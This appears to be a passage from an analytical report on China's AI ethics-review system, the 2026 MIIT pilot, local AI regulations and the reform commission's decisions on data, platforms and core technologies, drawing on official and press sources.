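Some companies set up ethics committees before the rules required them, including SenseTime, a computer-vision company, in 2020 and Alibaba in 2022. More recently, Soul, a social app popular with young people, established an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026, according to 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026). These announcements show that the committees exist, but not whether they ever stop a project.

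Ministries should have better information, because institutions must register their ethics committees within 30 days of setting them up and report on the committees' work by 31 March each year. But neither set of measures requires the government to publish the register.

Liu Junrong, an ethicist at Guangzhou Medical University, told Zhang (2026), in *AI与伦理*, that ethics committees differ widely in ability and that some members do not understand new fields. Liu was speaking about medicine, where ethics review has the longest history, so the problem is probably worse in AI companies. In July 2026 CCTV News reported the launch of Yijian 2.0, an AI agent for ethics review that now also handles AI projects, mainly medical ones. The software could make weak committees better informed, or it could make it easier for them to approve files without much thought.

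The government's main effort to get the system working is a pilot that the industry ministry announced on 9 May 2026. Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) listed algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence on AI among the risks behind it. The pilot covers provinces with national zones for AI innovation, each of which nominates one or two cities. The new work it creates is for local governments. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions to carry out reviews, a duty that already existed under the two sets of measures.

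According to SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review*, the pilot was to run from 1 June to 30 November. Cities were to help set up committees and service centres, review real projects and turn what they learned into technical standards, with more than five standards expected. Provincial authorities had to conduct at least three expert re-reviews. Re-reviews of the same kinds of AI project had been required since December 2023, so the ministry's decision to set a target of three in six months suggests that they had been uncommon.

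Vice-minister Xin Guobin spoke about the industry ministry's AI plans at a press conference on 26 August. Officials there said that several cities were carrying out reviews, according to The Beijing News, which gave no figures for projects reviewed or rejected. The cities' summary reports, due after the pilot ends, should contain these figures. Cities that do well can expect publicity and preferential funding, which gives them a reason to report success.

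Service centres are also at an early stage. In MLex's *China MIIT think tank plans AI ethics-review center as oversight expands* (2026), an official of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's research arm, said that in the second half of 2026 the academy would speed up work on a centre to review projects and advise companies. Small developers without a committee will depend on these centres, and the centres' independence will matter if the companies they review also pay them for advice.

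### Local regulations, the safety framework and the AI law

Shenzhen and Shanghai passed AI regulations before any of these measures existed. Shanghai's has been in force since 1 October 2022 and Shenzhen's since 1 November 2022. Both mainly promote the industry but also provide for a city-level ethics body. Only Shanghai's calls for a list of high-risk AI products and services and a compliance review of each. Shanghai's regulation applies to the products and services companies sell, while the national ethics measures apply to their development.

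TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published the AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024 and a second version in September 2025. Both versions describe in some detail the risks that AI could escape human control or help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. However, the Framework is guidance and does not oblige anyone to submit a project for review. The duty to review projects comes from a separate text that has little connection to the Framework.

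A general AI law could do so. In August 2023 a research group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences published an unofficial draft, translated in DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023). It would require a government permit for AI on a "negative list". The State Council's legislative plans for 2023 and 2024 included an AI law, but the 2025 plan dropped the specific bill and referred more generally to legislation for healthy AI development. In October 2025 the legislature added provisions on AI to the Cybersecurity Law. For penalties, the 2026 AI Measures refer to that law and three others, none of which is an AI law.

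### Social risks and dangerous capabilities

Outside readers disagree about the review's purpose. CSET's introduction to the August 2025 draft says the aim is to confirm that AI does not endanger lives or undermine the "Communist Party-led social order". The re-review list largely supports this reading, since two of its three AI entries concern influence on people's minds or public opinion. The examples the government gave when it launched the pilot also support it.

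The third entry is the best evidence for a wider purpose. It would cover software that drives a car or controls a power station, and under the controllability criterion reviewers consider whether people can intervene. But the entry applies to systems built for situations that involve risks to safety or health. A general-purpose language model may not fit because it has no single intended use, even if it could help someone write malware or design a pathogen. It is more likely to be on the list because a popular chatbot can influence public opinion. Article 26 could then exempt it from re-review and leave the matter to the CAC.

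The CAC examines generative AI before public release. Carvao, in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China’s Model To Washington*, compares American plans for testing powerful models to this system. The comparison fits the timing of the tests better than their subject, because the Chinese technical standard for these assessments deals mostly with content, such as politically forbidden material, discrimination and violations of personal rights.

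Geopolitechs rates the ethics measures more highly, likening their continuing oversight to the regulation of medicines and finding that they put more weight on controllability than Western frameworks do. The comparison with medicines is generous, because a drug regulator is independent of the manufacturer and demands trial results, while an AI developer's own committee reviews a plan for a model that does not yet exist. The 2026 AI Measures do not require the developer to test for dangerous capabilities once training is under way. The project's leader must report changes in risk, and the committee can then halt the work, but this depends on the leader noticing the change and being willing to report it.

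Ethics review has one advantage over the CAC's rules on generative AI, which cover services offered to the public. It applies to research and development, including models that a company never releases. If a model became dangerous inside a laboratory, only the ethics committee would already have a duty to monitor the project.

Some advisers to Chinese officials regard loss of control over AI as an ethical matter. In April 2025, the China Center for Information Industry Development, a think tank under the industry ministry, listed five ethical risks of AI: loss of control, violations of rights, discrimination, social harm and unclear responsibility. At the August 2026 press conference, the ministry's plans for keeping AI under human control involved risk monitoring, a database of security flaws and research on aligning AI with human values, but The Beijing News reported these plans separately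 from ethics review.

The industry and science ministries could extend the review to dangerous capabilities without a new law, because they can change the re-review list themselves. SESEC reports that findings from the pilot's expert re-reviews will inform updates to the list. Adding models that could assist in serious attacks or evade human control would bring them under expert re-review if the ministries also narrowed Article 26.

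## The Commission's decisions on data, platforms and core technologies

Ethics is a small part of the Commission's decisions on technology. Between March 2019 and September 2022 it approved at least eight other documents that affect how Chinese companies and laboratories obtain data, funding and customers. Only three appear to be public in full. For the other five, outsiders depend on Xinhua's reports of the meetings, which give each document a paragraph at most, and on what agencies did afterwards.

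| Approved | Subject | Publication | Later step with the closest link |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 March 2019 | AI and the real economy | No full text | Shared wording in the State Council's "AI+" opinions of August 2025 |
| 26 November 2019 | Markets for factors of production | In full, 9 April 2020 | Pilots in ten areas from September 2025 |
| 30 August 2021 | Anti-monopoly and fair competition | No full text | State Anti-Monopoly Bureau, November 2021 |
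| 24 November 2021 | Three-year plan for the science system | No full text | Restructuring of 533 key laboratories |
| 19 April 2022 | Digital government | In full, 23 June 2022 | Guide to a national system for government data, October 2022 |
| 22 June 2022 | Basic systems for data (the "Data Twenty Measures") | In full, 19 December 2022 | National Data Administration, 2023 |
| 22 June 2022 | Large payment platforms | No full text | State Council regulation on payment companies, in force since May 2024 |
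| 6 September 2022 | "New national system" for core technologies | No full text | Central Science and Technology Commission, March 2023 |

Some links in the last column are based on an explicit reference or a shared phrase, while the weaker ones are based on little more than timing.

### Data as a factor of production

Factors of production are the inputs an economy uses, traditionally land, labour and capital. In October 2019 a Central Committee plenum added data to the Party's list of factors that should earn a return according to their contribution. Less than four weeks later the Commission approved the factor-market opinions, which cover land, labour, capital, technology and data. The opinions gave agencies work to do on an idea that had not originated with the Commission.

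Under the section on data, they are to open public records, such as business registrations and weather data, and standardise data collection in fields including AI. The section leaves property rights for further study. The State Council's General Office published a plan for regional pilots in January 2022, but the State Council approved ten pilot areas only in September 2025, nearly six years after the Commission's meeting.

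Property rights in data are hard to define because several companies can use the same records at once, copies cost almost nothing, and the people described in the records have claims of their own. The Data Twenty Measures, named after their 20 points, avoid deciding who owns data and instead divide control into three rights that different parties can have at the same time: to hold data resources, to process and use data, and to operate data products.

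Suppose a haulage company fits 2,000 lorries with sensors that record speed, braking and engine temperature. The company collected the data lawfully, so it holds them and can decide who gets access. It signs a contract allowing an AI developer to use the data to train a model that predicts breakdowns. The developer has a right to process and use the data, but the contract bars it from passing on the raw records. The model's forecasts are a data product. If the contract also gives the developer the right to operate that product, it can sell forecasts to insurers and garages and pay the haulage company an agreed share, without anyone having to settle who owns the sensor readings.

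The example becomes harder once other parties make claims. Trip records can identify drivers, so the law on personal information applies. Under the Data Twenty Measures, those whose activity helped generate data should also be able to obtain or copy that data, which could include the drivers. If the lorry manufacturer receives the same readings through its own software, there are two holders. The Measures contain no rule for deciding between them, so the outcome depends on contracts and bargaining power.

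Xinhua's report of the June 2022 meeting included the three rights, so the basic design was public six months before the final document was issued. The Central Committee and the State Council issued that document jointly, but because it was a set of opinions, it could not create property rights that courts must enforce.

Later measures filled some of the gaps. The institutional reform of March 2023 created the National Data Administration under the NDRC, which opened that October and is responsible for advancing the "basic systems" for data named in the title of the Data Twenty Measures. The finance ministry issued rules, in force since January 2024, on when companies may record data on their balance sheets as intangible assets or inventory, a subject on which the Measures had called for experiments. In 2025 the legislature revised the Anti-Unfair Competition Law to forbid companies from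 using fraud, coercion or the circumvention of technical protections to take data that another company "lawfully holds". The revision gives the haulage company a legal claim against a company that takes its data in these ways, but it doesn't turn all three rights into property.

The digital government opinions dealt with the state's own data. The State Council issued them about two months after the Commission's approval, and its General Office published a guide to linking the data systems of ministries and provinces in October 2022. A State Council regulation on data sharing between government departments has been in force since August 2025. The path from the Commission's approval to binding rules is fairly clear in this case, though the rules bind officials and not companies.

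### Platforms

The decisions on platforms mostly confirmed a campaign that was already under way. Regulators had stopped the stock market listing of the payment company Ant Group in November 2020 and fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021. When the Commission approved the anti-monopoly opinions that August, Xinhua's report referred to the results of this enforcement. In November the government raised the rank of its antitrust office and renamed it the State Anti-Monopoly Bureau. The following June the legislature amended the Anti-Monopoly Law to bar companies from using data, algorithms or platform rules for monopolistic purposes. The opinions may have contributed to both changes, but outsiders cannot check this without the text.

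The payment-platform plan of June 2022 is equally obscure. In July 2023 regulators fined Ant about 7.1 billion yuan, and in December the State Council published a regulation on non-bank payment companies to replace central bank rules from 2010. Mu Hong's *进一步全面深化改革面临的形势与任务* (2026), published in the Party School newspaper *Study Times*, lists stronger supervision of large payment platforms among the financial reforms of 2021–25. Mu still ran the daily work of the Commission's Office when the article appeared in January 2026, so it is a favourable insider's account.

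### Core technologies

The decision of 6 September 2022, on a "new national system", had larger institutional consequences. "National system" (举国体制) means concentrating the whole country's resources on one goal, as in the nuclear weapons and satellite programmes of the 1960s. The "new" version is supposed to work in a market economy, with companies doing much of the research. It targets technologies for which China depends on foreign suppliers, such as advanced chips. The plenum of October 2019 had already used the phrase, and American restrictions on the telecommunications company Huawei had since made this dependence more damaging. A month after the Commission's meeting, the United States imposed much broader controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them.

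According to Xinhua's report, the opinions would have the state choose a limited number of fields that matter to industry and national security, identify the technologies to pursue in each, and assign research teams and money across institutions. The report also called for an "authoritative" system of decision and command under the Party centre. It said companies should have the main role in innovation and the government should change how it manages science. The report did not name the fields or give a budget.

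The results are mixed even in official accounts. Mu reports that 16 national laboratories are operating steadily and that spending on basic research rose by more than 70 per cent between 2020 and 2024. Total research spending rose by about half in that period, so the share going to basic research grew. Mu also cites companies' share of research spending, which is over 77 per cent but was already about 77 per cent in 2020. Mu concedes that China's dependence on others for key core technologies has not fundamentally changed.

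The effects of the three-year science plan of November 2021 are harder to determine. Mu lists it first among reforms that include the restructuring of 533 key laboratories. But the national five-year plan of March 2021 had already called for that restructuring, so the Commission was probably speeding up or organising existing work. The effects of an older, narrower decision are easier to trace. In February 2020 the Commission approved a pilot giving researchers ownership, or long-term use, of inventions they make at work. The science ministry and other departments issued the pilot plan that May for 40 universities and institutes. According to Mu, researchers have received such rights to more than 4,000 inventions, though that figure doesn't show how many became products.

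The legacy of the 2019 opinions on AI and the real economy (the production of goods and services, as opposed to finance) is mainly their wording. Xinhua's report described the aim as an "intelligent economy" marked by cooperation between people and machines, integration across sectors, and shared creation. The State Council had used almost the same description in its 2017 AI plan and used it again in its "AI+" opinions of August 2025, so the Commission was continuing an existing policy. It is unclear whether the 2019 opinions changed what any ministry did, because no text is available to compare with later measures.

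### The Central Science and Technology Commission

In March 2023, a Party plan for reorganising Party and state institutions created the Central Science and Technology Commission, which sets science strategy, decides on major national research projects and coordinates the national laboratories. It also coordinates reform of the science system, which had been part of the reform Commission's remit. Official reports have named Ding Xuexiang, a vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee, as its head. The new body closely matches the authoritative command system that the September 2022 decision on core technologies called for, so the two are very probably connected.

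The science ministry now serves as the new commission's office, which brings it closer to the top of the Party. But it no longer directly reviews or manages individual research projects, and other ministries took over much of its work in their fields. The industry ministry, for example, took charge of policy for high-tech industry and science parks. That transfer probably helps explain why the industry ministry later drafted the 2026 AI Measures, even though the science ministry had written the Opinions and the 2023 Measures.

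The reorganisation also moved the National Science and Technology Ethics Committee. It had become a coordinating body of the State Council under the plan that the reform Commission approved in 2019. In 2023 it became an academic and professional committee of experts under the leadership of the Central Science and Technology Commission. As a committee of experts, it has less standing to give ministries orders, but it now answers to a Party body that has ample standing to do so.

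On the public record, the Central Science and Technology Commission cleared the 2023 Measures, since the notice issuing them cites its agreement and not the reform Commission's. "Agreement" (同意) is weaker evidence than "deliberated and approved", because it does not show that the members met to discuss the text. The science ministry led the drafting and serves as the new commission's office, so the same officials may have handled the request for agreement and the reply.

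The reform Commission continued to make science policy. It approved opinions on the leading role of companies in innovation in April 2023, a pilot on pay at universities and research institutes that July, opinions on basic systems for innovation in February 2024, and opinions on an open environment for research that June. None of these was specifically about AI. Because both bodies work on science policy, the boundary between them is loose, although ethics and the direction of major research now belong more naturally to the newer one.

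### The 2024 plenum and the meetings since

The Central Committee's Third Plenum of July 2024 adopted a resolution with more than 300 reform measures, due for completion by 2029. One measure is to "institute oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence", in the official English version. The Chinese word translated as "safety", *anquan*, covers both safety from accidents and security against attack. The measure appears in a passage on public safety, alongside disaster response, food and drugs, and biosecurity. Two other passages call for better mechanisms to develop and manage generative AI, and for stronger governance of science and technology ethics.

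The resolution places ethics under research management and AI safety under public safety, which leaves room for different agencies to lead on each. It sets no criteria for judging whether a model is dangerous and names no regulator.

Trivium China's *The CCCDR is back in business* (2024) identified the Commission's meeting on 29 August 2024 as its first since the plenum. The Commission approved a plan dividing the resolution's main measures among central Party and state departments, as well as documents on free-trade zones and on extending farmers' land contracts. The headline of Xinhua's report stressed organising and carrying out the work. According to Mu, the two General Offices issued the division of tasks, and the Commission's Office drew up an implementation plan with a master list showing who is responsible for each measure, what they must produce and when. Supporters of the accelerator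 reading emphasise this sort of coordination, though the list does not show that the work is done faster.

For more than a year, that was the last meeting the public knew of. In September 2025 Trivium China reported a Party institute's count of seven meetings since October 2022, one more than the press had covered. Trivium suggested that unannounced meetings probably dealt with sensitive subjects such as economic security. Mu has since reported that Xi chaired a Commission meeting in February 2025 that approved opinions on long-term care insurance. This is almost certainly the seventh meeting. Long-term care insurance is not a sensitive subject, though the agenda may also have included items that were.

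No later central meeting appears to have been made public by early December 2026. This is weak evidence that the Commission is inactive, since the February 2025 meeting also went unannounced, and the Commission's Office and special groups can work without a full meeting. Provincial commissions remain active. On 20 October 2026, Hunan's commission approved documents on rural property trading, farm machinery and township finance, and heard a report on inspections of key reforms, according to Hunan Daily's *沈晓明主持召开省委全面深化改革委员会会议* (2026). The article mentions studying Xi's statements on reform but no recent meeting of the central Commission.

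The evidence that the Commission is meeting less often is stronger than the evidence that it has stopped meeting. Trivium China counted seven meetings in Xi's third term, compared with at least 15 by the same point in his second. One possible reason is that the 2024 resolution had already set the agenda to 2029, leaving the Commission more to supervise than to approve. Another is that newer Party bodies have taken over some of its subjects, as happened with science and finance. A loss of interest in reform could also explain the decline, and the public record doesn't establish the cause.

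### Who leads on AI

Judging by the official summary, the Party's 2025 rules on central coordinating bodies cover how these bodies should behave, for example by doing proper research before deciding, but not which body handles which subject. The rules followed a 2023 reorganisation that, Mu reports, cut the number of coordinating bodies of the Party centre and the State Council from 133 to 73. That should reduce overlaps, but several bodies could still claim responsibility for AI.

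The Politburo sets the general direction. *人工智能扎根千行百业* (Economic Daily, 2026) reported in early August that a Politburo meeting had called for a better system of AI governance and further work on "AI+", the programme to spread AI through the economy. The State Council's 2025 opinions on "AI+" make the NDRC responsible for coordinating the programme. The Central Science and Technology Commission has authority over national research priorities and the ethics committee, while the industry ministry runs AI ethics review and the CAC regulates services offered to the public. No public document appears to put any one of these bodies in charge of AI as a whole.

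The reform Commission still has influence through the plenum's tasks. Mu promises work on laws, policies, application rules and ethical norms for AI, in words that closely follow the Central Committee's October 2025 recommendations for the next five-year plan. Mu's "we" could mean the Commission's Office or the leadership in general. The master list of reform tasks should show which department has to build the AI safety oversight system, but the Office has not published the list.
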